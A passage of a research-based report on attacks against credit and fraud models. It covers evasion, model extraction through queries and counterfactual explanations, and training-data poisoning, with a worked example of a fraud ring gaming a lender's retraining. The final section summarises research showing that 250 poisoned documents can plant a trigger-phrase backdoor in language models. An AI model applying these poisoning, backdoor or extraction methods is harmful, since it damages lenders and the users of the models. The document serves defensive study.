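| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| CCFD | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |

The average of 3.7 on Lending Club comes from 11 records across three runs. With the same budget, but with the rules and the attacker's limits built in, the attack succeeded on an average of 2,832.3 records, about a tenth of the test loans. The filtered figure was lower because it counted only the valid applications that a careless attack produced by chance, whereas an attacker who knows the instalment formula can follow it deliberately. CCFD served as a control because its features are scrambled, so nobody can write financial rules for them.

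Restricting the attacker led to more successes on Lending Club. With only the rules built in, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions, but just 73% of those records were valid. With the attacker's limits added, it changed almost the same number, and all of the records were valid. The unrestricted attack probably produced invalid records because it also changed bureau fields, such as the number of open accounts, and broke rules that the repair step does not cover. Changing only the fields that a borrower controls was enough to change the prediction.

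On IEEE-CIS the attacker's limits had the opposite effect, cutting the successes from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the features an attacker can change overlap with those the model relies on. A loan model depends heavily on what borrowers state or choose, while the payment model gets much of its information from columns that the payment company generates internally and a fraudster cannot edit. This is probably the benchmark's most useful finding for model designers, because it suggests that the choice of features can improve security more than the choice of algorithm.

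The figure of 4.3 is probably too low, however. The repair step restores a category by setting its largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. With a budget of 0.1, the true entry can fall only to 0.9 and a false one can rise only to 0.1, so the repair always restores the true category. As Zeng and colleagues describe the procedure, the attack can never switch a payment to another category, although a real fraudster does this by using a different card or buying a different kind of product.

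The Lending Club figure, by contrast, may overstate how often the attack would help an applicant. Zeng and colleagues count any changed prediction, so some of the 2,832 successes may be good loans that the attack made look bad. Djilani and colleagues altered only loans that had ended in default, which is closer to what a dishonest borrower would do, and their attack still removed most of the model's ability to identify these loans.

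FraudBench gives weaker evidence about tree models, because Zeng and colleagues tested them only with query-based attacks, none of which had the rules built in. On Lending Club, Square Attack changed 290 of XGBoost's predictions, compared with 2,797 of the neural network's. On CCFD, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. Only about ten payments in that test set were fraudulent, so neither number is precise, but the gap is wide enough to show that a model can withstand one attack and fail under another.

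The protocol can change which model looks best. On IEEE-CIS under Square Attack, the neural network ranked first of the three model types before invalid records were filtered out and last afterward, while XGBoost went from last to first. If a payment company picked its model from such a comparison, its choice would depend on how the tester handled invalid records.

### Training on manipulated records

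Adversarial training is the defence that researchers have studied most. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered records. Formally, the developer looks for the model parameters *θ* that solve

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *Δ* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), label) ]

Here *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, *Δ* is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the training records. The inner maximum represents the attacker choosing the most damaging allowed change to each record, and the outer minimum represents the developer adjusting the model to minimize the average loss under those changes. In practice, the developer alternates between the two steps, using an attack such as CAPGD to approximate the inner maximum.

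In the toy model, suppose any defaulter might add four years to their time in the job, which lowers *z* by 0.8. Training on such records would tend to shrink the weight on job tenure. If the weight fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the same lie would lower *z* by only 0.2. However, the model would then make less use of tenure for honest applicants, even though it is informative for them.

Zeng and colleagues compared this defence with two that need less computation. Input clipping pulls any value more than three standard deviations from the mean back to that limit. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, here a logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. The table shows PR-AUC under attack, with the rules and the attacker's limits built in except on CCFD, which has none. The first column gives the undefended network's score without an attack.

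| Dataset | No attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Input clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Clipping could not help much because the attack moves each numerical feature by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, which keeps an ordinary record well inside the limits. Clipping also discards information about unusual payments, which may be why it made the model worse on three of the four datasets. The ensemble did best on CCFD but very badly on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, so averaging several models does not guarantee safety. Zeng and colleagues treat the ensemble as a different model, not as a defence for the network, and they don't explain its poor results.

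Adversarial training did well on the three datasets that have rules. Its results on Lending Club and IEEE-CIS were suspiciously good, because the trained network scored higher under attack than the undefended network did without an attack, and an attack shouldn't make detection easier.

Niewzwaag and colleagues encountered the same puzzle in September 2026 and offer an explanation. They trained three types of model on a subset of nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans and tested each against several attacks that could change only features an applicant could plausibly influence. Besides FGSM and a projected gradient attack, they used DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that moves an application across the decision boundary, and "salt-and-pepper" noise, which sets some values to their minimum or maximum. The table shows the percentage of defaults that their transformer, a type of neural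 network, caught after different kinds of training.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 65.6 | 50.5 | 73.9 |
| FGSM | 68.4 | 94.4 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| Mixed attacks | 75.0 | 95.4 | 75.6 | 72.8 |

After FGSM training, the model caught 94.4% of defaults under FGSM attack but only 68.4% with no attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute this partly to FGSM shifting the features it attacks by a set amount, which the model learns to recognise. Since their attacks push defaulting loans towards approval, the shift is a sign of a bad loan. A real applicant who exaggerates income by some other amount would not produce that shift. DeepFool makes changes of varying size, so the 64.6% of defaults caught under it is a better guide to what FGSM training achieves.

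The table also shows that the transformer caught fewer defaults on unaltered loans after FGSM training, a drop that isn't visible in the usual summary figures. The share caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%, or about 900 more missed defaults among roughly 12,300. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.6% because the model flagged fewer loans altogether, and most loans are good. Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that the more complex models need not sacrifice ordinary performance, but this change is a loss for the lender, because a missed default usually costs far more than a good customer turned away.

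The lender might recover most of this loss by lowering its cutoff, which would catch more defaults but also refuse more good borrowers. This could work because FGSM training hardly changed the model's ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random good loan above a random bad one, which went from 0.905 to 0.901. Training on a mixture of attacks avoided most of the problem. The resulting model caught 75.0% of defaults when there was no attack, and it held up far better against DeepFool.

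The effect of adversarial training also depends on the type of model. Simonetto and colleagues applied it to five neural networks on Lending Club data, then attacked them with a combination of CAPGD and genetic search. Under attack, one network caught 7.9% of defaults before the training and 70.3% after it. Another, which had been the most robust of the five, fell from 53.6% to 12.1%. A third stopped catching any defaults, even without an attack. A lender therefore has to test the model again after adversarial training, on both unaltered and manipulated records.

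Most of these experiments alter the features directly, but a card thief controls only the payments, which the fraud system turns into features such as the average amount spent in a day. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) attacked the raw data during training and calculated the features from the altered data. On real card-fraud data, their method prevented performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks and reduced performance by less than 7% when there was no attack. A payment company that faces fraudsters every day might well accept that reduction, but a lender that seldom sees manipulation might not.

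Tabular foundation models need a different version of the defence. These pretrained models use a table of labelled records to predict new rows without retraining, so much of their information about a task comes from the table. Djilani and colleagues replaced rows of the table with manipulated versions that kept their correct labels, and left the model's parameters unchanged. This raised the share of Lending Club defaults that TabPFNv2 caught under attack from 9.0% to 41.2%, with no loss on unaltered records. Retraining the parameters on manipulated records raised it to only 12.0%.

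### Checking what applicants say

Adversarial training reduces what an applicant can gain by lying. A lender can also verify an applicant's statements, by confirming time in the job with the employer or reading income from payroll data. The applicant can then no longer change those fields by lying. The fall from 93.7 to 4.3 on IEEE-CIS gives some idea of the effect of taking fields out of an attacker's control, although it came from a simulation, not a trial of verification by a real company.

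Checking everything is slow and annoys honest customers, so it makes sense to check only the statements that decide the outcome. Suppose the lender has reliable figures for the debt ratio but only the applicant's word for the years in the job. It can rescore each application with zero years. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.10 scores 17% even then, so the lender can approve the loan without contacting the employer. The applicant from the first section, with a ratio of 0.20 and five years in the job, goes from 10% to 23%. This approval depends on the five years, so the lender should confirm them.

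Forged documents can get past verification, and so can an applicant with a stolen identity, because the history the lender checks belongs to someone else. A lender can't verify some other fields at all, because the applicant chooses the loan's amount and term, and its stated purpose is only an intention. These fields should probably carry little weight in the score unless they predict default very well.

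Some lenders also use monotone models, in which increasing a feature can move the score in only one direction. For instance, the developer can require that a higher debt ratio never lowers the estimated risk, all else being equal. Without this requirement, a complex model may sometimes lower the estimated risk when an applicant reports slightly more debt, and a gradient attack is good at finding such cases. The toy model is already monotone, and the lie about six years in the job still worked. However, the only lies that work on a monotone model are obvious ones, such as a higher income or a longer career, which a loan officer would think to check.

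### People paid to game a score

The attacks in these benchmarks come from software with full access to the model or thousands of free attempts, whereas someone deciding whether to game a real score considers the cost and the likely gain. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their budget doesn't measure monetary cost, and Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out incentives and the checks lenders make.

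*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya in which 1,557 people installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use such records to predict whether a person will repay. In some weeks the researchers paid participants to change a single behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent in the evening. In other weeks they offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10 at the time, if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. Some participants saw the exact formula and could move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn, while others had to guess.

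The single-behaviour weeks let the researchers estimate what each behaviour costs to change. In their model, a person who makes *a* extra calls or texts incurs a cost of ½*ca*², so each extra one costs more than the last. If every action earns a reward *b*, the person does best to stop at *a* = *b*/*c*. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the newest version of the study, puts *c* at 0.035 for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 1.11 for calls received, in US cents. A reward of one cent per action should therefore bring roughly 29 extra texts in a week, but only two extra calls made and one received. The exact number depends on how good each person is at gaming the rule.

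The researchers then built scoring rules that account for how hard each behaviour is to fake. The ordinary rule for guessing income subtracted about 0.5 shillings for each text a person sent. The new rule subtracted about 0.1, plus a further 0.12 for texts sent in the evening, and kept most of the weight on calls made, which are harder to fake in bulk. This method resembles adversarial training, except that it bases the allowed changes on measured human behaviour instead of an arbitrary limit.

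In the 2020 version of the study, disclosing the formula reduced the predictive performance of ordinary rules by 23% on average and that of the new rules by about 8%. The 2026 appendix gives the errors that the model of behaviour predicts for the final income rules. The ordinary rule's error rises from $3.57 when the formula is secret to $3.88 when everyone knows it, while the new rule's error rises from $3.58 to $3.59. The new rule is therefore only one cent less accurate while the formula stays secret, a small loss for protection against disclosure, since applicants tend to find out how such formulas work. A lender that can't run such an experiment can ask people how hard each behaviour would be to change. A rule based on such answers had a predicted error of $3.64 after disclosure.

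Participants who wanted to look rich really did change how they used their phones, so the app's data was accurate and verifying it would not have caught them. But their behaviour no longer indicated wealth as it had in the training data. Real borrowers also change their behaviour in this way. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts.

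False statements are a separate problem, and the same paper describes cases from poverty programmes. When a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who was eligible for benefits, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. The researchers who studied that case mention anecdotes of families hiding assets and "borrowing and lending children". A home visit might reveal a hidden television, but it would be less likely to expose a borrowed child who is living in the house at the time.

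Lenders should welcome some real changes. An applicant who pays down a credit card to get a better score has less debt and is probably a safer borrower. Björkegren and colleagues leave such behaviour out of their model, which covers only actions that affect the score and not the outcome. The studies of Lending Club data don't separate changes that affect the outcome from those that affect only the score. When Niewzwaag and colleagues let an attacker lower a card balance, they keep the label "default", which is right if the applicant faked the balance but may be wrong if they paid down the debt.

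The Kenyan participants also differed greatly from criminals. They had been invited to game the rule, faced no penalty, and stood to gain about $10. A person seeking a loan of several thousand dollars would put in more effort, and a gang could automate the work. With software that sends messages from hundreds of phones, an extra text takes almost no effort, so a rule based on how hard the participants found it to change their behavior would protect the lender against people like them rather than against criminals.

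## Copying a scoring model through its answers and explanations

An attacker who wants the weights of the toy model does not have to break into the lender's computers. Three queries are enough, provided that the lender answers with a probability and lets the attacker choose the value of both features:

| Debt ratio *d* | Years in job *y* | Probability of default | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.92% | −2.0 |
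| 1 | 0 | 88.08% | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 9.98% | −2.2 |

The attacker computes the log-odds in the last column from the probability *p* in the column before it, as ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). With both features at zero, only the constant remains, so the constant is −2. Raising *d* from 0 to 1 raises the log-odds by 4, so the weight on debt is 4. A year in the job lowers them by 0.2, so the weight on years in the job is −0.2. The attacker now has the whole model, and this is the simplest case of model extraction.

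A logistic model with *k* features has *k* + 1 unknown numbers, so *k* + 1 well-chosen queries reveal it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied logistic models this way with 41 queries on average. At the prices Google then charged for predictions, a copy would have cost less than ten cents.

Rounding the probabilities gives little protection. To two decimals the three answers are 0.12, 0.88 and 0.10, which yield a constant of −1.99 and weights of 3.98 and −0.205. The last figure is accurate partly by luck. Anything from 0.095 to 0.105 rounds to 0.10, so the attacker can be sure only that the weight lies between about −0.31 and −0.10. The attacker can narrow this range by spacing the queries further apart. Two applicants with a debt ratio of 0.5, one new to the job and one ten years into it, score 0.50 and 0.12. Dividing the difference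 in log-odds by ten puts the weight between −0.21 and −0.19.

If the lender returns only "approved" or "refused", the attacker has to search for the point where the decision changes. For applicants with no time in the job, the toy model switches from approval to refusal at a debt ratio of 0.153. An attacker who starts with the range 0 to 1 and halves it with each query needs ten queries to find that point to within 0.001. With ten more queries, the attacker finds that the switch for applicants with five years in the job is at 0.403. Each year in the job therefore raises the limit by 0.05, and the lender approves anyone whose debt ratio is below 0.153 + 0.05*y*, where *y* is the number of years. The attacker can now predict every decision, but not the probabilities, because many sets of weights produce the same boundary. In the tests by Tramèr and colleagues, the boundary search took about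 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as when the model returned probabilities.

An ordinary applicant can't carry out this attack because the lender won't score an invented person. The attacker needs a broker's or vendor's connection that accepts any set of feature values.

### Trees, neural networks and substitutes

A decision tree gives the same score to everyone who ends up at the same leaf, so the score can identify the leaf. An attacker finds the tree's thresholds by varying one feature at a time and noting where the score changes. Tramèr and colleagues trained a 26-leaf tree on public German credit records, put it on the commercial service BigML, and used another account to rebuild it exactly with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes.

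This doesn't carry over easily to forests and boosted models, which combine many trees. To copy these models or neural networks, attackers usually send records to the model and train a substitute, using the model's answers as labels. The copy's fidelity is the share of new records on which it agrees with the original. Tramèr and colleagues reached over 99.9% fidelity on a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, using 11,125 queries that returned probabilities.

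*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with tighter query budgets, copied five types of model on six public datasets, none of them about credit. The attack starts from a few real records and mixes their values to create varied new ones. It then takes pairs of records that get different answers and tests points between them to find where the answer changes. Finally, it moves one feature at a time to just above or below a quartile, one of the three values that divide the attacker's own sample into quarters.

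On Adult, a set of US census records for predicting whether someone has a high income, 1,000 queries produced a copy of a random forest with 87.5% fidelity, but a copy of a decision tree with only 71.2%. About three quarters of the people in the dataset have low incomes, so a model that gave everyone the same answer would probably have matched the decision tree at least as well. The attack reached only 86.4% on a logistic model that returned probabilities, but the equations above should copy such a model almost perfectly with far fewer queries, so these results understate the danger to simple models. The tests also left out neural networks and boosted trees, so they give no direct evidence about two of the model types that lenders care about most.

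### How good a copy has to be

Whether 87.5% is good enough depends on what the copy is for. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of these attacks, distinguishes a copy that matches the original on every possible input, one that matches it on realistic data, and one that does the same job well. A rival lender needs only the third kind, which would let it stop paying for each score or avoid spending years collecting repayment records.

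Someone planning to falsify an application needs a copy of the model that is accurate near the cutoff. They can run the thousands of trials in the genetic search described earlier on the copy, so the lender sees only the final version. The copy may not have to be very accurate. Tramèr and colleagues cite work on neural networks in which about 80% agreement was enough to find inputs that also fooled the original. A copy can also help an attacker learn about the people in the training data, because some attacks of that kind work better with access to a model's internals.

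### What explanations give away

The least revealing form of explanation is the list of reasons in a refusal letter. The order of the reasons gives an attacker an inequality between the model's weights, rather than the equation that a probability gives. In the first section's example, the refused applicant had 0.10 more debt ratio and one year less in the job than the average for people who only just passed, and the letter put debt first. An attacker who knows those averages can infer that the weight on debt is more than ten times the weight on a year in the job. Another applicant, with a debt ratio of 0.35 and one year in the job, gets the two reasons in the opposite order, which shows that the weight on debt is less than forty times the weight on a year (the true figure is twenty).

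Feature attributions are more precise because they give a number for each feature's contribution to the score. For a logistic model, the common method SHAP can calculate this contribution as the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. If a debt ratio of 0.40 adds 0.4 to the log-odds and a ratio of 0.20 subtracts 0.4, the weight is 0.8 / 0.20 = 4, whatever the average is. Two such explanations, for applicants who differ in every feature, reveal all the weights, even in a model with hundreds of them.

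Explanations are less clearly useful to an attacker who trains a substitute model. The AUTOLYCUS attack uses attributions to choose which features to change in the next query. When Magara and colleagues chose the features at random instead, fidelity was on average 0.16 percentage points higher, a negligible difference. LIME explanations also describe features in ranges, and placing queries at the edges of those ranges raised fidelity by up to 41 points. But LIME's default edges are quartiles of the background data, which the attackers could usually estimate well enough from their own records. Hiding the edges cut the fidelity of AUTOLYCUS's copy of one logistic model from 80.4% to 39.5%. Magara and colleagues' own attack, which uses no explanations, reached 91.6% on the same model. However, their experiment used attributions only to rank features and ignored the attributions' sizes, which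 reveal a logistic model's weights.

Counterfactual explanations, of the form "you would have been approved if", can reveal the most about a model. As before, 0.10 of debt ratio or four years in the job counts as one unit of distance. The closest approved record to the applicant with a ratio of 0.40 and two years has a ratio of 0.371 and 4.3 years, a change of 0.29 units in debt and 0.59 in tenure. The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the change in each feature is proportional to its weight. Tenure changed about twice as much as debt, so one unit of tenure counts twice as much as one of debt. Four years are therefore worth 0.20 of debt ratio, or 0.05 a year. Since the new record also lies on the boundary, a single answer is enough for the attacker to work out the rule, which took twenty queries to find without explanations.

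*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can copy a linear model with any number of features from one counterfactual, if the service uses a smooth distance measure such as straight-line distance. If the service instead adds up the changes to each feature, the counterfactual usually changes only one feature ("you would have been approved with five years in your job"), and the attacker may need *k* + 1 answers for a model with *k* features. These shorter explanations are also easier for applicants to act on, so making the model harder to copy does not require making the explanations less clear.

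Decision trees and random forests can also be copied exactly. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) query the record at the centre of the range of possible values and ask for its closest counterfactual, the most similar record that gets a different answer. The feature that changes marks a threshold. They split the range there and repeat the query in each part until all records in each part get the same answer. They tested the method on data that included credit records and the COMPAS data on reoffending. It needs a service that finds the closest counterfactual within any range the caller names, which Magara and colleagues say real services rarely offer. However, approximate counterfactuals are not necessarily safer. Two older attacks that train substitute models did better with approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones, probably because the approximate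 ones were more varied.

### The applicant's right to reasons

US law asks only for the least revealing kind of explanation, the short list of reasons described in the first section.

EU law requires more. An Austrian mobile-phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was good. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, the company relied on an Austrian provision that generally denies access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret, according to datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

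The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, and national law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A company that claims a secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. The court added in its judgment, CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), that providing a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, but that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

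That second option is a counterfactual, so the court has suggested the form of explanation that can reveal the most about a model. The conflict is limited, though, because the right covers a decision about one's own data, and a lender may be able to satisfy it by naming a change to a single feature that would have altered the decision. This shows the applicant one point on the model's decision boundary. Applicants could pool their letters, and for a linear model with 20 features, about 20 exact and sufficiently varied counterfactuals would determine the boundary. Rounded answers or a more complex model would raise that number. A broker's connection that explains any record on demand is a greater risk, but the lender can leave explanations out of it and send them only to people it has assessed.

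### Limits, account checks and monitoring

A limit on queries protects a scoring model only if each answer reveals little about it. Suppose a lender allows a broker 50 queries a day. At the averages Tramèr and colleagues found, a broker who sees probabilities could copy a logistic model on the first day, while one who sees only decisions would need 41 days. The lender should therefore remove the probability from its answers, or replace it with a few broad bands, before setting the limit.

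Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks through explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) cite this as a weakness of query budgets and note that extraction with few queries can look like ordinary use. Lenders are better placed than most services to resist such attacks, because they can require every query to concern a real person with a credit file. An attacker with stolen identities can meet that condition, but has to accept those people's debts and payment histories. If the lender fetches these features itself, the attacker can't set them to convenient values such as 0 and 1, and most of the methods above become much slower.

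Monitoring looks for the traces these methods leave, such as long runs of records that differ in one feature or that repeatedly halve the range where the cutoff could lie. Honest brokers leave similar traces when they try several loan amounts for a customer, so after an alert the lender should probably call the broker before blocking access. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the evidence that budgets and monitoring stop explanation-based copying is partial or indirect. They also warn against relying on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what a system reveals, because it protects the people in the data and not the model. Tramèr and colleagues give the extreme example of a model whose weights are all set to zero regardless of its training data, which is perfectly private but trivial to copy.

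### Auditing a model without publishing it

A secret model is hard to hold to account because outsiders can't tell whether it is fair, or even whether the lender used the model it claims to use. The procedure in C-203/22 lets an authority or court see information that the public can't. An auditor with the same access could run thousands of test cases and publish only the findings.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to check which model an agency ran without revealing the model's contents. The design is for language models that help assess grant applications, but a lender could adapt it. The model runs in a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's operator can't read. The processor signs a record containing the result and digital fingerprints of the model, the scoring criteria and the application. An auditor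 compares the fingerprints with those of the approved version, and a mismatch shows that someone substituted a different model or altered the application.

Bicakci states that this does not prove a decision fair or correct. A biased model can produce valid signatures, so someone still has to test how it treats different groups. These tests require the auditor to send many records and see precise scores, which is the same access an attacker needs to extract the model. The lender should therefore run the tests on its own premises, or at least protect the auditor's login as carefully as the model file.

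## Corrupting the data a model learns from

Poisoning changes the lender's model itself, unlike evasion and extraction. The attacker adds misleading examples to the model's training data, so the next version makes mistakes that benefit the attacker, even on applications that nobody has altered.

In label flipping, the attacker changes the recorded loan outcomes, for example from "defaulted" to "repaid", without altering the borrowers' details. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes how flipped labels could lead a credit model to approve risky loans or reject good borrowers. The attacker needs write access to the repayment records, which an employee or a debt-collection supplier may have but an applicant does not.

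Inserting records doesn't always require access to the database. Someone with access can invent borrowers, but an outsider can add real records by taking out loans and then actually repaying or defaulting on them.

A backdoor ties an answer chosen by the attacker to a rare pattern of features, called the trigger. Suppose an attacker adds many records of repaid loans of $7,310 over 60 months for a boat to the training data. The model may learn that this combination is safe and approve anyone who asks for exactly that loan, while everyone else gets their usual score. The attacker has to control some training records and reproduce the trigger later, so a trigger made of credit-bureau entries would be of little use to a borrower, who can't easily change them.

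### Sixty small loans

Imagine a lender that sorts past loans into brackets of similar borrowers and refuses any bracket where more than 20% defaulted. In one bracket, 30 of 100 past loans defaulted, so the lender refuses full loans there. It still offers starter loans of $200 to almost anyone, and it counts every loan equally when it retrains. A fraud ring takes 60 starter loans in the bracket and repays them all. The default rate is now

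30 / (100 + 60) = 18.75%

and the lender begins to approve loans of $5,000. If each starter loan cost $20 in interest, the ring has spent $1,200, and it gets back more than four times that from the first $5,000 loan it doesn't repay.

If the lender had 10,000 earlier loans, the ring added only about 0.6% of all the records but 37.5% of those in the bracket, which is the share that matters here. Each leaf of a decision tree works much like this bracket. The toy model from the first section would be harder to shift, because all 10,000 loans together determine its three numbers.

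Criminals already repay loans to gain lenders' trust. The Federal Reserve's *Payments Fraud Insights* (2019) describes fraudsters who invent identities, build good credit histories for them, then borrow to the limit and disappear. They repay to improve the credit files of these identities rather than to corrupt a lender's model, but their repayments still enter the training data.

### Outcomes that never arrive

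The ring did not need access to the lender's computers because the lender retrains its model on borrowers' behavior. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) notes that spam filters are the classic target of poisoning for the same reason, since spammers supply part of the training data. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an e-commerce risk system that retrains automatically whenever the seven-day average of its main performance indicator falls by 5%. Human experts supply the new cases, so an attacker would have to mislead them too.

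Lenders don't find out right away whether a loan will default. If a default means 90 days past due, the ring has at least three months after its bracket opens before its own missed payments count against it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that poisoned data may enter retraining before anyone detects it when labels come late. In this case, the error corrects itself. If honest borrowers in the bracket still default 30% of the time, a little over 20 of their completed loans will push the default rate back above 20%, but the ring may have left by then.

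An attack that makes borrowers look riskier than they are may cause an error that never gets corrected. For example, a lender might make no starter loans and have a bracket where 15 of 100 loans defaulted. If someone takes out seven small loans in that bracket and keeps the money, the default rate rises to 22/107, or 20.6%, and the lender stops lending to the bracket. It then refuses good borrowers and never finds out that they would have repaid. A rival that wanted those customers would have a motive for the attack, and the money from the unpaid loans would cover its cost.

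The missing outcomes can outnumber the known ones. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines a German bank that received 9,780 credit applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 5,780 would have defaulted. Lenders often use a statistical method called reject inference to estimate the missing outcomes, but the paper finds that the bank's data are not enough to determine how large the correction should be.

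*The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) suggests that lenders find out by approving a small share of the applicants they would normally refuse. In experiments on three real datasets, approving 2–5% was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. Ordinary accuracy was highest when none of them were approved, which is a good reason not to judge a credit model by accuracy alone. The policy gives a fraud ring another way into a closed bracket, but if the lender approves a random 5%, the ring has to file about 1,200 applications to get 60 loans, and the lender should notice that many.

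### Experiments on scoring models

Most experiments give the attacker far more access than the ring has. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) assume an attacker who can read and edit the whole training table. The attacker first trains their own model and uses its gradient to find one set of small changes that pushes almost any record towards the chosen answer. They then apply those changes to a random 1% of the training records and relabel those records. Any model later trained on the table has a backdoor.

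On US census records, this attack made XGBoost classify 98.5% of records with the trigger as high-income, although only 24% of people in the data have high incomes. Accuracy on ordinary records stayed at about 85%. The attacker designed the trigger on a neural network without ever seeing the XGBoost model.

The card-fraud result is harder to interpret, though it appears even stronger. XGBoost passed 99.87% of triggered payments as legitimate, but 99.8% of the payments in this dataset are legitimate anyway. Tajalli and colleagues define success as the share of triggered inputs that get the chosen label, so unless they counted only fraudulent payments, a model with no backdoor would score about as well. The reverse attack, which made the model flag 99.93% of triggered payments as fraud, is more convincing. It would help someone block honest customers' payments, but not get fraudulent ones approved.

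The trigger keeps each feature within the range found in the data, but Tajalli and colleagues don't describe any check that the features are still consistent with one another. A lender that recomputes instalments and ratios might therefore catch many of the poisoned records.

A false record in a tabular foundation model's table takes effect immediately, without retraining. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) chose a target record whose prediction an attacker would want to change, then replaced another row in the table with a mislabeled copy of it. Across 30 datasets, a single mislabeled copy of the target record reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Correctly labeled copies reversed almost none, so the false label caused the effect. The next table gives the percentage of correct predictions reversed on three of the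 datasets.

| Data | Rows in the table | TabICL, one copy | TabPFN, one copy | TabICL, three copies | TabPFN, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 2,400 | 3 | 15 | 90 | 73 |
| Card fraud | 2,400 | 55 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| Breast cancer | 455 | 43 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

The attack failed on the credit data with one copy but succeeded with three, which make up 0.125% of the rows. The card-fraud figures come from only about 30 payments, five of them fraudulent.

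Alparslan's attacker can write to the table and knows the target's details in advance. A loan officer who records outcomes and then applies for a loan would meet both conditions. An outsider might come close by repaying a small loan and applying again with nearly the same details, but Alparslan tested only exact copies.

In conventional models trained on the same tables, one copy of the forged row reversed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions, 52% of CatBoost's (a boosted tree model) and 1.8% of a logistic regression's. The forest's result is probably due to how it samples. Each tree normally trains on a random draw that includes any given row about 63% of the time, so most of the trees train on the forged row, and the forest predicts by majority vote.

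Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, compared several kinds of attacker access, using records of network traffic instead of loans. With 10 poisoned rows out of 2,000, a backdoor made TabPFN-2.5 classify 96% of triggered attacks as harmless, and TabICL over 99%. The trigger set features to ten standard deviations above the mean, which a simple range check would reject. Flipping 5% of the labels without a trigger left accuracy at about 99%. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the table did no systematic harm, even when choosing 20% of them. That is mildly reassuring about honest-looking data, but they measured accuracy over many records, and the ring only wants to change one bracket.

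### 250 documents in a language model

A few hundred documents can be enough to poison a language model, though the amount of text these models learn from once made poisoning seem impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

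The number of poisoned documents probably matters more than their percentage of the training data because clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the model learns from the poisoned documents. The same may be true of a backdoor in a scoring model, but not of the ring's attack, which would have had less effect in a larger bracket. If the bracket had held 1,000 loans with 300 defaults, 60 repaid loans would have lowered the default rate only from 30% to 28.3%.

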